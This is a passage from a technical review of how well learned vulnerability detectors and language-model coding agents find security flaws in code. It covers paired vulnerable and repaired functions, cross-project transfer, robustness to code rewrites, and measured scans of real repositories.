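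| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 points |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.6% | −2.0 points |

The fine-tuned models gave the same answer to both versions in at least 95% of pairs. GPT-4 did so in 79% to 93%, depending on the prompt.

GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning could tell the two versions in a pair apart slightly better than chance, but not well enough to be useful. It got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* concludes that GPT-4 did no better than guessing because guessing got more pairs right, but guessing also reversed about as many pairs as it got right.

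A model that gives the same prediction for the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function has learned features that they share, such as the function's purpose, variable names, operations and project style. Functions that parse untrusted input contain more flaws than most, so a model that recognises them could help a reviewer decide where to look. But it can't distinguish the flawed version from the repaired one, so a maintainer who fixed the function would keep getting the alert. In a mature project that has repaired many flaws, much of the code that resembles past vulnerabilities has already been fixed.

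Risse and Böhme ran an earlier paired test on 26,200 functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. They used six transformer models from the same family as CodeBERT, the best of which reach about 70% accuracy on Devign. On the pairs, the models' average accuracy was worse than guessing. Mislabelled data may explain some of this failure. The pairs come from Devign, and in the PrimeVul audit only 36% of a sample of Devign's "vulnerable" functions had a flaw. If a commit fixed nothing, both versions are harmless, and a detector that correctly labels both safe is marked wrong on one.

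### Fine-tuned language models

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built two training sets from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes to find out what fine-tuning teaches larger models (*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*). Both sets contain the same 24,747 vulnerable functions, but one adds 19,418 repaired versions and the other adds the same number of unrelated harmless functions. They fine-tuned five open models of seven to eight billion parameters on each set, with and without written reasoning. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning used in training after seeing the correct label, the weakness type and the commit message.

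The table gives recall and then the false-positive rate for one of the models, Qwen3-8B. The other four behaved similarly in most settings.

| Harmless examples in training | Written reasoning | Test with unrelated functions | Test with repaired functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | No | 84% / 23% | 97% / 94% |
| Unrelated functions | Yes | 61% / 27% | 63% / 60% |
| Repaired functions | No | 77% / 75% | 72% / 62% |
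| Repaired functions | Yes | 50% / 48% | 49% / 43% |

After training on unrelated functions without reasoning, Qwen3-8B separated vulnerable from harmless code fairly well, but it flagged 94% of the repaired versions as vulnerable. Its F1 on the repaired test was 72.7%, compared with about 71.8% for flagging everything. Training on repaired versions didn't help much. The resulting model's recall was only ten percentage points above its false-positive rate on repaired code, and it could hardly tell vulnerable functions from unrelated ones.

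Huang and colleagues credit written reasoning with reducing false alarms on repaired code, from 94% to 60% for Qwen3-8B. But reasoning mostly made the models flag less code overall. Qwen3-8B's recall fell almost as much, from 97% to 63%, so the gap between its recall and false-alarm rate grew only from about three points to four. Across the five models, the gap was 2 to 3 points without reasoning and 3 to 6 with it.

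The 94% figure may also be too high. The two test sets should contain the same vulnerable functions, yet Qwen3-8B caught 84% of them in one and 97% in the other. If the team split the two datasets separately, most of the vulnerable functions in the repaired test would also have been in the unrelated training set. The model would then have trained on near-copies of the repaired functions that were labelled vulnerable, which would raise both its recall and its false-positive rate.

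Larger repairs were slightly easier to recognise. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 50% on the pairs that differed least to 63% on those that differed most. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models rely on the amount of changed text, but they acknowledge that small changes are harder for any reader to recognise. The correlation for individual functions was also very weak (at most 0.07 in absolute value).

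*Calibration Without Comprehension* gives models more of the code around each flaw. Its 834 samples are the vulnerable and repaired versions of code from 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Two reviewers kept the type definitions and other functions needed to see the flaw. The study tested eight models as released and 15 fine-tuned ones, made by training three base models on each of five datasets. The best model, CodeLlama, was 52.1% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

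Several models reached about 50% accuracy by giving the same answer for nearly every sample. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable samples from before 2025 but recognised only 4.5% of the repaired ones as safe. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of the vulnerable samples and recognised 93.6% of the repaired ones as safe. Telling the models which weakness to look for barely changed their average accuracy.

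Fine-tuning could reverse Llama 3.1's original bias towards "safe", but it didn't teach the model to separate vulnerable code from repaired code. The model flagged 1% of vulnerable samples after training on PrimeVul and 90% after training on VDISC, a dataset labelled by static analysers. These results only partly support the study's conclusion that each base model has a bias that fine-tuning can't correct. Qwen3-4B, which had originally answered only about a third of the questions, gained the most, and the study attributes this mainly to the model answering more often.

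This study tested models from 2023 to 2025 without worked examples or tools, so its results are also weak evidence about current systems.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

A detector that has learned to recognise a flaw should give the same answer if someone renames a variable or adds a comment. Risse and Böhme tested this with 11 transformations that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, including renaming the function, reordering its parameters, inserting code that never runs and pasting training code into a comment. They applied the transformations to Devign and to VulDeePecker, a dataset that includes many artificial programs.

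The transformations lowered accuracy on Devign by 2.5 points on average and F1 on VulDeePecker by 4.3 points. The drop on Devign is a noticeable share of what the models had learned, because labelling every function harmless would already give an accuracy of about 54%, and the best models reach only about 70%.

Risse and Böhme then applied a transformation to the training data as well. When the training and test data had the same transformation, the models recovered 69% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. When the transformations differed, the losses were larger than without any added training examples, by 30% on Devign and 78% on VulDeePecker. The models had learned to ignore only the particular change in their training data, not irrelevant changes in general. A new project differs from the training projects in many such ways at once, so this result makes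 it more likely that style contributes to the cross-project drop. However, the experiment didn't test unseen projects.

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a much larger effect. It applied 16 transformations to Devign's 2,732 test functions, and the predictions of VulBERTa and PLBART changed in 49% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with Risse and Böhme's results, because their six models included these two and showed only small drops. If half of a model's answers changed regardless of whether they were right, its accuracy would fall from 65% to about 50%. Some transformations applied to only three functions, so the 49% may depend on how the study averaged its results.

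Huang and colleagues tried seven similar changes. Their models lost between 3.9 and 7.2 points of F1 without written reasoning and at most about one point with it, although their scores with reasoning were lower to begin with.

### The same program as text and as a syntax tree

In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the whole notation in which a model reads a program. (This is not the Chen who led the DiverseVul work.) They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 3,100 artificial C and C++ programs from Juliet and tested it on 2,740 Java programs, about half of them vulnerable, from the OWASP Benchmark, a public test suite for security tools.

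The team gave the model each test program first as source text and then as a syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from the code, without retraining the model in between.

| Qwen3-8B | Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Text | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Before fine-tuning | Syntax tree | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuned on text | Text | 94.8% | 86.6% |
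| Fine-tuned on text | Syntax tree | 72.3% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuned on syntax trees | Syntax tree | 98.7% | 99.5% |

Giving the text-trained model syntax trees instead of text cut its false-positive rate from 86.6% to 58.3%. Of its 1,147 false alarms, 427 disappeared and 53 new ones appeared. The programs and the model were the same, so the change in notation must have caused these differences. The researchers think that fine-tuning taught the model to react to C and C++ function names and phrasing, and that the tree format disrupts these triggers. They note as evidence that false alarms fell most for weak random numbers, which depend on particular function names, and much less for command injection. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because an unfamiliar format could also make the model flag less code.

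The improvement is smaller than the drop in false alarms suggests, because recall fell too. An alert multiplied the odds that a program was vulnerable by 1.09 on text and by 1.24 on syntax trees. Training on syntax trees brought no benefit. In Llama 3.1, the switch reduced the false-positive rate only from 98.3% to 90.5%. The text-trained Qwen model had a similar false-positive rate of 55.4% when it read Python programs as trees.

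More training on text made false alarms worse. After training on about 70,700 programs, Qwen3-8B flagged every safe Java program. Its F1 stayed at about 68%, the score a detector would get on this benchmark by flagging every program. Even the small training set raised the false-positive rate for insecure cookies, a weakness missing from the training data, from 0% to 81%. The training had therefore made the model more likely to flag code in general.

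### Word counts and particular tokens

Risse and colleagues trained a classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, to test how well a detector can score without information about a program's structure. Its F1 scores were comparable to the best published ones, which they report as 67.9% on Devign, 96.5% on BigVul and 48.3% on DiverseVul.

Matching the best score on Devign shows little, because flagging every function there gives an F1 of about 63%. Results on BigVul are more informative, since only about 5% of its functions are labelled vulnerable. A classifier that ignores the order of statements can't distinguish a length check before a copy from one after it, so most of BigVul's labels must be predictable from words alone.

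This experiment shows that the datasets allow such a shortcut, but not that neural detectors use it. Some word counts are also legitimate evidence of a vulnerability, since functions that copy memory are more likely to overflow a buffer than functions that don't.

Chakraborty and colleagues found more direct signs in Real-Vul. They plotted the embeddings of the four detectors they tested in two dimensions. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model turns a function before classifying it. Vulnerable and other functions overlapped heavily, though this may be partly due to the plotting method, because points that are separate in hundreds of dimensions can land on top of each other in two. Chakraborty and colleagues also read a set of false alarms by hand and concluded that the models often responded to specific tokens, regardless of what the surrounding code did. This fits the renaming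 and word-count results, but a person's judgement of why a model raised an alarm is weaker evidence than a test that changes the token and records the model's new answer.

### What a single function cannot show

Even a detector that reasons well may lack the information it needs. Risse and colleagues audited 300 functions and found that 151 were actually vulnerable, but a reader could not establish this from the function alone in any of the 151 cases. The two researchers who made these judgements agreed on 98% of them before any discussion.

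In the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, for example, a function divides by a parameter called `num_splits` without checking it, so the program crashes if the value is zero. If every caller rejects zero first, there is no flaw.

In 73 of the 151 cases, the answer depended on what another function does, and in 64 on the arguments that callers pass. The rest depended on global definitions, data types or the system the program runs on. Risse and colleagues also argue that many harmless functions would be vulnerable if different code called them. The same text could therefore deserve opposite labels in two projects. A detector trained on one project's functions would carry assumptions about that project's callers into the next, which is one way a project's conventions can cause false alarms.

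Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on learned detectors published at leading venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function is vulnerable. The researchers conclude that this task is ill-defined and that high scores on it are not evidence that a detector can find vulnerabilities.

Their audit supports a narrower conclusion, that missing context limits how accurate a function-level detector can be but doesn't make every function-level score meaningless. A function's text may not prove that it is vulnerable, but it can still make a flaw more or less likely. A function that divides by an unchecked parameter is riskier than one that checks it first, and a detector could learn to rank the two correctly without seeing any callers. The standard of proof also matters, because the BenchVul team found real flaws that they judged recognisable from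 one function alone.

Missing context also does not fully explain the failures on matched pairs. When a repair adds the missing check inside the function, the model's input includes the change, and a model that had learned what such checks do should at least give the repaired version a lower vulnerability score. The fine-tuned PrimeVul models rarely gave the two versions different labels.

Supplying more code has not been enough either. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, the released models scored 44.0% on pre-2025 samples that involved a single function and 46.2% on those that included several functions or files. On the 2025 samples, they scored 46.2% on single functions and 44.1% on several functions or files, but the second group had only 17 samples. Reviewers had already picked out the relevant code for these models, whereas a tool that scans a whole repository has to find it first.

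## Experiments that try to make detectors transfer to new projects

Researchers have tried to improve transfer by changing the loss function, the model's input, the training examples and the way the model reaches an answer. Several of these changes raised scores on unfamiliar code, but most of the gains were measured in tests where vulnerable functions were far more common than in a real repository, or where the test code may have come from projects in the training data.

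### Giving vulnerable functions more weight

A model trained mostly on harmless code can keep its training error low by flagging very little, and many detectors also flag very little on unseen projects. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to correct this on their 95 held-out projects.

Class weights worked best. Training turns each wrong score into a penalty and adjusts the model to reduce the total. Class weights multiply the penalty on vulnerable functions by the ratio of harmless to vulnerable ones, about 12 to 1 in the merged data. Suppose a share p of the functions that look alike to the model are vulnerable. Without weights, the score that minimises the penalty is p. With a weight of w, it is

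wp / (wp + 1 − p)

At w = 11.7, this score exceeds 0.5 when p is above about 0.08, so in theory class weights have much the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.08.

The second method, a soft F1 loss, penalises the model according to an approximate F1 calculated from its scores. The third picks a project at random and then a function from that project, so a small project counts as much in training as Linux.

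The table shows the results for CodeT5 Small, a code model with 60 million parameters. The alert counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training method | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Real alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 7.24% | 1.78% | 13.35% | 9.39% | 65 | 422 |
| Class weights | 17.48% | 3.24% | 16.95% | 17.21% | 157 | 769 |
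| Soft F1 loss | 5.90% | 0.24% | 48.18% | 10.52% | 53 | 57 |
| Balanced by project | 5.90% | 1.31% | 14.52% | 8.39% | 53 | 312 |

With class weights, the model found 92 more vulnerable functions and raised 347 more false alerts. This was a worthwhile change because precision also rose, so the model did more than flag extra code. The results for CodeBERT and PolyCoder were closer to the formula's prediction. Their recall and false-positive rates both rose by 70% or more and their precision fell slightly, but their F1 still improved by two to three points.

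In a repository of 20,000 functions with 20 vulnerable ones, the weighted CodeT5 Small would find three or four of them and raise about 650 false alerts. The soft F1 version would find one and raise about 50 false alerts. A team with little time for review might prefer the soft F1 version, although its F1 is much lower. But the soft F1 loss gave CodeBERT and PolyCoder a precision of about 11%, so CodeT5 Small's 48% may be a lucky result from one training run.

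Balancing by project lowered the F1 of all three models on unseen projects, with CodeBERT's falling from 11.94% to 7.21%. Many projects supply only a few functions, so the model probably trained on the same ones repeatedly and memorised them.

### Following values through a function

Names and coding style change from project to project, but a null pointer causes the same crash everywhere. Steenhoek, Gao and Le (2024), in *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection*, therefore built DeepDFA, a graph network that ignores variable names and tracks where values come from. (Steenhoek also led the 2022 study of nine detectors.)

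The design imitates data-flow analysis, a long-established technique in compilers. Take a function with four statements. Statement 1 sets the pointer `str` to NULL, meaning that it points to nothing. Statement 2 tests a condition, and if the condition holds, statement 3 gives `str` newly allocated memory. Statement 4 uses the memory that `str` points to. For each statement v, the analysis works out which assignments could still be in force:

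OUT[v] = GEN[v] ∪ (IN[v] − KILL[v])

IN[v] combines the lists from all the statements that can run just before v. GEN[v] holds the assignments that v makes, and KILL[v] holds those that it overwrites. Each list has one digit for each of the function's three assignments, the third of which is made by statement 4. Statement 2 passes on [1 0 0] and statement 3 passes on [0 1 0]. The two paths meet at statement 4, where IN is [1 1 0]. The first digit is still 1, so `str` may be NULL when the program uses it.

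These digits mean something different in every program, so a model can't compare them across projects. DeepDFA describes each assignment by the function it calls, its data type, its constants and its operators. Its dictionary holds the 1,000 most frequent values of each property in the training data, and these values covered 79% of the assignments in the test data. A project's own allocation function would usually be missing from the dictionary. The network then passes the descriptions along the program's execution order for five steps.

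Steenhoek and colleagues tested the models on BigVul functions, first from projects seen in training and then from projects left out of training, and averaged the results over five draws.

| Model | F1, unseen projects | F1, mixed projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA with UniXcoder | 78.07 | 89.85 | 11.77 |
| UniXcoder | 76.72 | 86.30 | 9.58 |
| LineVul | 71.37 | 84.03 | 12.66 |
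| DeepDFA | 68.58 | 70.49 | 1.91 |

DeepDFA had the smallest drop but also the lowest score on unseen projects. A small drop alone is weak evidence of a good detector, since the score of a detector that flagged every function would not drop if prevalence stayed the same. The combined model had the highest score on unseen projects, 1.35 points above UniXcoder alone, although its drop was larger than UniXcoder's.

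It is also doubtful that DeepDFA's score comes from tracking values through the code. On BigVul's standard test data, a version that used only data types, which can't show whether a pointer is NULL, had an F1 of 68.04, and the full model had 68.26. The F1 was also about 68 whether the model trained on 755 functions or on 150,908. DeepDFA caught 93% of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable, although Chen and colleagues found only 25% of the BigVul labels they sampled to be correct, and Risse and colleagues found 39% in a later sample. These results suggest that the model learned a simple clue that appears throughout BigVul and would still be there if the data were split by project.

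The team also tested the models on DbgBench, a set of bugs in C programs that professional engineers had diagnosed. DeepDFA flagged 8.7 of 17 faulty functions on average and passed 3 of 5 repaired ones, while LineVul and UniXcoder flagged nothing. Steenhoek and colleagues take DeepDFA's results as evidence that it generalises, but guessing at random with even odds would on average flag 8.5 faulty functions and pass 2.5 repaired ones.

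### Aligning a labelled project with an unlabelled one

The user of a detector has plenty of code from the new repository and lacks only the labels. Domain adaptation uses that unlabelled code in training. An encoder, written G, turns each function into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns from the labelled source project. At the same time, training pushes the encoder to make functions from the two projects look alike. The simplest form of a method called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) minimises

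classification error on the source + λ × ‖mean of G(source) − mean of G(target)‖²

where λ sets how much alignment counts. Other methods add a second network that guesses which project each function came from, and train the encoder to defeat it. If the encoder succeeds, the numbers no longer carry the project's style, and the classifier should work on both projects.

*Cross Project Software Vulnerability Detection via Domain Adaptation and Max-Margin Principle* (2022) proposes DAM2P, a method of this kind that also places the boundary between vulnerable and harmless code as far as possible from the nearest examples (the max-margin principle). Small remaining differences between the projects should then push fewer functions across the boundary.

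DAM2P reached an F1 of 93.33% with FFmpeg as the labelled project and the image library LibPNG as the unlabelled one. MMD reached 77.78%, and the older detector VulDeePecker, trained on FFmpeg alone, reached 75%. The other eight adaptation methods scored between 80% and 90.91%.

The test set was probably very small. Many of the scores are simple fractions, such as 14/15, 7/8 and 3/4, and a test set with 16 vulnerable functions could produce ten of the eleven scores exactly. In that case, one more false alert would lower DAM2P's F1 by three points, putting it below the next-best method. The test also looks easy, since even the detector without adaptation scored 75%, while no model in Chen and colleagues' main experiment reached 12% on unseen projects.

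Alignment can also cause false positives when vulnerabilities are rare in the target project. Suppose 10% of the source functions are vulnerable but only 0.1% of the target functions are. To make the two projects look the same, the encoder must move harmless target functions to where the source's vulnerable ones lie, and the classifier will flag them. The user must also retrain the model for each new repository.

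### Cleaner data and harder examples

Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, in *Data and Context Matter*, attribute poor transfer largely to noisy training data and short inputs. Their dataset, VulGate, merges and cleans functions from ten earlier datasets and adds flaws published up to May 2025. It has 236,663 functions from 792 projects, about half of them vulnerable. They estimate that 89% of the data is hard negatives, meaning harmless functions nearly identical to vulnerable ones. In a typical pair, the only difference is that one function copies text with `strcpy` and the other with `strncpy`, which limits the length, so the model can't separate them by project or topic.

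On BigVul, raising the input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased UniXcoder's F1 from 84.7% to 94.2%, but this result doesn't concern unseen projects.

Safdar and colleagues tested models trained on VulGate on three further datasets. On 14,586 functions described as coming from PrimeVul, a later version of UniXcoder had an F1 of 89.1%. They compare this with the 21.4% that UniXcoder scored in the original PrimeVul study and call their results a breakthrough in generalisation. But 51% of their test functions were vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in the original test set. Their model's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 14%, and at a prevalence of 2.7% its F1 would be about 26%, so nearly all of the apparent gain comes from the change in prevalence. The source of the test data is also unclear, because it has 7,422 vulnerable functions and PrimeVul has only 6,968. They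 excluded functions that overlapped with the training data but didn't exclude whole projects.

The second set has 78 vulnerable and 1,805 harmless Linux functions from 2024 and 2025. The UniXcoder model caught 64% of the vulnerable ones and raised about three false alerts. If those rates held where 0.1% of functions were vulnerable, more than a quarter of its alerts would be real. LineVul did far worse in *From Lab to Reality*, catching none of 100 Linux vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025. However, the UniXcoder model was probably trained on Linux code, and its paper doesn't describe how the team chose the harmless functions.

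Claude wrote the third set, 150 vulnerable and 150 harmless pieces of code, which three security experts checked. UniXcoder caught 50% of the vulnerable ones with a precision of 92%, while CodeBERT caught 10.3%. Both models had trained on VulGate, so training on better data was not enough to make CodeBERT transfer. The study did not train either model on an older dataset and test it on these three sets, so it can't show how much VulGate contributed.

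### Training a model to reason about code

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They expected the model to depend less on familiar patterns if it worked through what a program does.

Two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each analysed every training example eight times, and the team kept the shortest analysis that reached the correct answer. When every attempt failed, the team wrote general advice on that type of flaw, such as checking that a divisor can't be zero, and asked the models again. This produced about 30% more usable examples. The team trained the small model first on the full analyses and then on shortened ones. On new code, the small model proposes a few possible types of flaw and then decides whether any is present.

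The choice of harmless examples mattered here too. When the team used only repaired functions as harmless examples, the model learned shortcuts, and some of the repairs were unsafe. The team then added ordinary harmless functions. Datasets like VulGate, which consist mostly of near-identical pairs, may have similar problems.

The table gives F1 scores, including scores on flaw types and a language absent from the training data. The second model started from the same base but was trained to answer without reasoning.

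| Model | Python, all types | Python, unseen types | C, all types | C, unseen types | Java (unseen language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| No reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |

Reasoning helped on unseen flaw types, but the model without reasoning did better on the full Python and C tests. The evidence for Python is thin because that test has only 142 functions, covering 24 flaw types, six of them unseen.

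The Java score looks the strongest but needs the most caution. All 5,809 Java examples are artificial programs from Juliet, and the training data included Juliet's C and C++ programs, which follow similar templates. About 53% of the Java examples are vulnerable, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.69, and the model without reasoning scored hardly better. VulnLLM-R learned something that carries over to another language, but the test doesn't show that it would work on a real Java project.

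Nie and colleagues also ran the model on five real projects that were not in its training data: Nginx, FreeRDP, libexif, Tika and ZooKeeper. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had modified them for a competition. An agent gave the model each function that outside input could reach, along with the functions on three randomly chosen call paths leading to it, and the model could request more code. The projects had 25 known flaws among 8,826 target functions. If each flaw is in one function, about 0.3% of the target functions are flawed.

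CodeQL found two of the flaws, and RepoAudit found one. VulnLLM-R found many more, about as many as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same agent, except on Nginx. It also had the lowest false-positive rate of the three models, but the other two had high rates. In FreeRDP, which has 3,347 target functions and two known flaws, o3 wrongly flagged 1,057 functions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 in all. Even a tenth of o3's false alarms would leave about 50 for each known flaw. The scoring was also generous, because a tool got credit for a flaw if it flagged any function that the repair had changed. Both commercial models date from early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

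On Nginx, the two commercial models sometimes found flaws that depended on code the agent had not shown them. Nie and colleagues suspect the models had already learned how Nginx works from their general training, in which case it was not really a new project for them.

Many of VulnLLM-R's false alarms came from missing context. For example, it flagged a function that checks whether a file exists and then opens it, because an attacker might swap the file in between. The file was probably in a protected system directory, where an ordinary user can't do that. The agent also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of five popular repositories, but that count doesn't measure its precision.

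### Predicting where a detector will fail

A warning that code is unfamiliar to a detector would be useful even if the detector's accuracy stayed the same. Ievtushenko and colleagues, whose paired test of vulnerable and repaired functions found the sharpest drop on unseen projects, tried to provide one. They run each new function through CodeBERT, take the output of its third layer, and rescale it so that a few directions don't dominate. The function's distance from the training data is one minus its cosine similarity to the most similar training function, so code that closely resembles something in the training data scores near zero.

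When a familiar function was paired with an unfamiliar one, this distance was greater for the unfamiliar one about 74% of the time. A fine-tuned version of CodeBERT was 83.4% accurate on the nearest tenth of the test functions and 47.9% accurate on the farthest tenth. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9% over the same range. Its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%, so it would have given little warning of the drop in accuracy.

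Distance was a much weaker guide to individual errors. It ranked a wrong CodeBERT prediction above a correct one 59% of the time and a wrong Qwen prediction above a correct one 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 71.6% on the nearest 30% of functions and 53.4% on the farthest 40%. Even in the nearest group, the detector flagged 33.7% of the repaired functions.

Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that tools act automatically on code close to the training data and send more distant code to an analyst. In a new repository, most of the code could end up with the analyst. Functions from withheld projects had an average distance of about 0.65, compared with 0.49 for functions similar to the training data. On the withheld projects, the detector flagged 50.7% of the repaired functions and was 51.7% accurate overall, so it caught only about 54% of the vulnerable ones. Users can use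 distance to recognise when not to trust the detector, but this doesn't make its alerts more accurate.

The team also tried contrastive training, which pushes the representations of vulnerable and repaired functions apart. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.4%, but the false-positive rate on repaired code also rose, from 39.5% to 41.9%.

### How closely the tests resemble a scan of a new repository

The next table compares the tests by whether their projects were new to the detector and by how common vulnerable code was.

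| Remedy | Test code | Projects absent from training | Vulnerable share of test functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | 95 open-source projects | Yes | 3.6% |
| DeepDFA | Projects from BigVul | Yes | About 6% in BigVul as a whole |
| DAM2P | LibPNG | Labels absent, code used in training | Unclear, perhaps 16 functions |
| VulGate | Recent Linux functions | Probably not | 4.1% |
| VulGate | Functions attributed to PrimeVul | Not ensured | 51% |
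| VulnLLM-R | Artificial Java programs | New language, similar templates | 53% |
| VulnLLM-R with an agent | Five modified real projects | Yes | About 0.3% |
| Embedding distance | Withheld projects | Yes | 50% |

Only the agent test of VulnLLM-R used new projects with vulnerabilities about as rare as in a complete codebase. It compared whole systems, so it doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning training from that of the agent's access to other functions. The class-weight experiment better isolates the effect of class weighting, which improved results on unseen projects slightly. The weighted model still missed more than four in five vulnerable functions.

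## Measured scans of real repositories with language-model tools

General coding agents find more known flaws than static analysers and raise far fewer warnings than most specialised language-model tools. The share of false warnings varies widely between agents. In the most detailed comparison, by Li and colleagues, about 20% of Codex's warnings on live projects were false, against 79% of Claude Code's. Nobody knows how many flaws either agent missed in those projects. The study first appeared in January 2026, and its revised version uses GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

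### How a pipeline and an agent each scan a repository

A specialised pipeline divides the search into fixed steps and uses a language model for some of them. IRIS, which scans Java projects, first lists every function that the project defines or imports, and the model identifies the sources, where untrusted data enters, and the sinks, where it could do harm. CodeQL then searches for paths from a source to a sink, and the model reviews each path and discards those it classifies as harmless.

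The other four pipelines in the study use the model in different ways. KNighter has it read past security fixes and write a checker for each kind of mistake. The Clang Static Analyzer, which follows possible paths through C code, then runs these checkers on the whole project. INFERROI has the model mark the statements that acquire, check or release a resource such as an open file, then looks for paths that acquire a resource without releasing it. LLMDFA, like RepoAudit, has the model itself follow data from function to function.

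A general agent chooses its own route through the repository, for instance by searching the text for calls such as `malloc`, so it may not examine every candidate. But it can recover from a bad first guess, whereas a pipeline that misses a source in its first step will miss every flaw that starts at that source.

### Recall on 265 known flaws

Li and colleagues first ran the tools on project versions with flaws that maintainers had already found. The 110 flaws in C and C++ are memory leaks, uses of memory after it is freed, and null-pointer dereferences, in which a program follows a pointer that points to nothing. The 155 in Java are resource leaks, unsafe file paths and three kinds of injection. A tool gets credit if it reports the labelled location, and it is scored only on the types of flaw it supports. The pooled percentages below are partly calculated from the published counts.

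| Tool | C/C++ recall | C/C++ precision | Java recall | Java precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 60.0% | 40.5% | 63.87% | 51.6% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 59.1% | 26.6% | 81.94% | 33.2% |
| CodeQL | 13.6% | 1.3% | 14.19% | 10.0% |
| SpotBugs | – | – | 14.84% | 2.4% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 0% | 6.67% | 0.3% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 31.4% | 7.4% |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 66.0% | 20.5% |
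| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 1.8% | 2.6% | – | – |

INFERROI's figures cover only the 50 resource leaks. The precision figures are lower bounds, because the study counted as false any warning that didn't match the known flaw in its file, even though the warning might point to another real flaw.

The tools' workflows affected recall more than their underlying models did. RepoAudit and Codex both used GPT-5.4, but RepoAudit found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws and Codex found 66. Replacing the pipelines' original models with GPT-5.4 did not substantially raise their recall.

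Codex missed 44 flaws in C and C++, and Claude Code missed 45. In 40 cases each, the agent either failed to recognise one of the project's own functions or never examined the call in question. Missed flaws also tended to be in larger files. In the image library ImageMagick, Claude Code looked at the right function but judged it safe because a later line releases the memory, although the function can return before it reaches that line.

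Some of this recall may come from memorisation, since the flaws are public. Li and colleagues read the agents' sessions and found no sign that the agents had relied on published records, which makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### False warnings on 24 live projects

In the second test, Li and colleagues ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, nine in C or C++ and fifteen in Java. These included five parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the build server Jenkins. Each tool searched each project for one type of flaw that the project had had before. Where a tool raised more than 300 warnings on a project, the researchers sampled 300. They gave the resulting 6,442 warnings to Codex, which inspected the code and labelled each one real or false.

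| Tool | Warnings per C/C++ project | False, C/C++ | Warnings per Java project | False, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 2.4 | 9.09% | 1.5 | 31.82% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.0 | 74.07% | 5.1 | 81.82% |
| CodeQL | 752.7 | 86.01% | 6.7 | 77.00% |
| Semgrep | 4.4 | 100% | 27.4 | 92.71% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 38.3 | 85.51% | – | – |
| SpotBugs | – | – | 67.2 | 86.21% |
| RepoAudit (Sonnet 3.5) | 54.3 | 92.77% | – | – |
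| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 22.3 | 78.73% |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 356.0 | 96.02% |

Codex's low false discovery rate is based on only 44 warnings. In C and C++, 2 of 22 were false (Wilson interval about 3% to 28%), and in Java, 7 of 22 were false (16% to 53%). Claude Code's rate was much higher, with 103 of 131 warnings false, and the gap between the two agents is too wide for chance to explain. Codex also reported more real flaws (35 against 28) with a third as many warnings.

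Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each agent checked before it reported. Codex made about 32 searches, file reads and other tool calls per warning, and Claude Code made about 21. At the study's prices, Codex cost more per warning than Claude Code ($2.93 against $1.77) but less per correct warning (about $3.70 against $8.30). The two agents ran on different models, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the agent software made Codex check more.

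Few warnings can also mean that an agent looked at little code. Codex raised no warnings on six of the 24 projects, and three on the kernel's network drivers, which have 3.9 million lines. It processed at most six million tokens on any project, including text it sent to the model more than once. At a typical ten or so tokens per line, it can't have read more than about 15% of those drivers.

### How far to trust the labels

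Codex labelled the warnings, including its own. People re-examined up to five warnings labelled real and five labelled false for each tool on each repository, 621 in all, and agreed with 94.36% of the labels. Codex never raised more than six warnings on one project, so people should have checked most of its warnings, which reduces the concern about Codex judging its own output.

Labelling errors matter more for the tools with the highest false-positive rates. Only 14 of the 352 sampled warnings from INFERROI with GPT-5.4 were labelled real. If 5% of the others were mislabelled, the number of real warnings would more than double, although over 90% of the sample would still be false. The labels come from inspecting code rather than from working exploits, so a "real" warning is one whose reported defect appears to exist, whether or not an attacker could use it.

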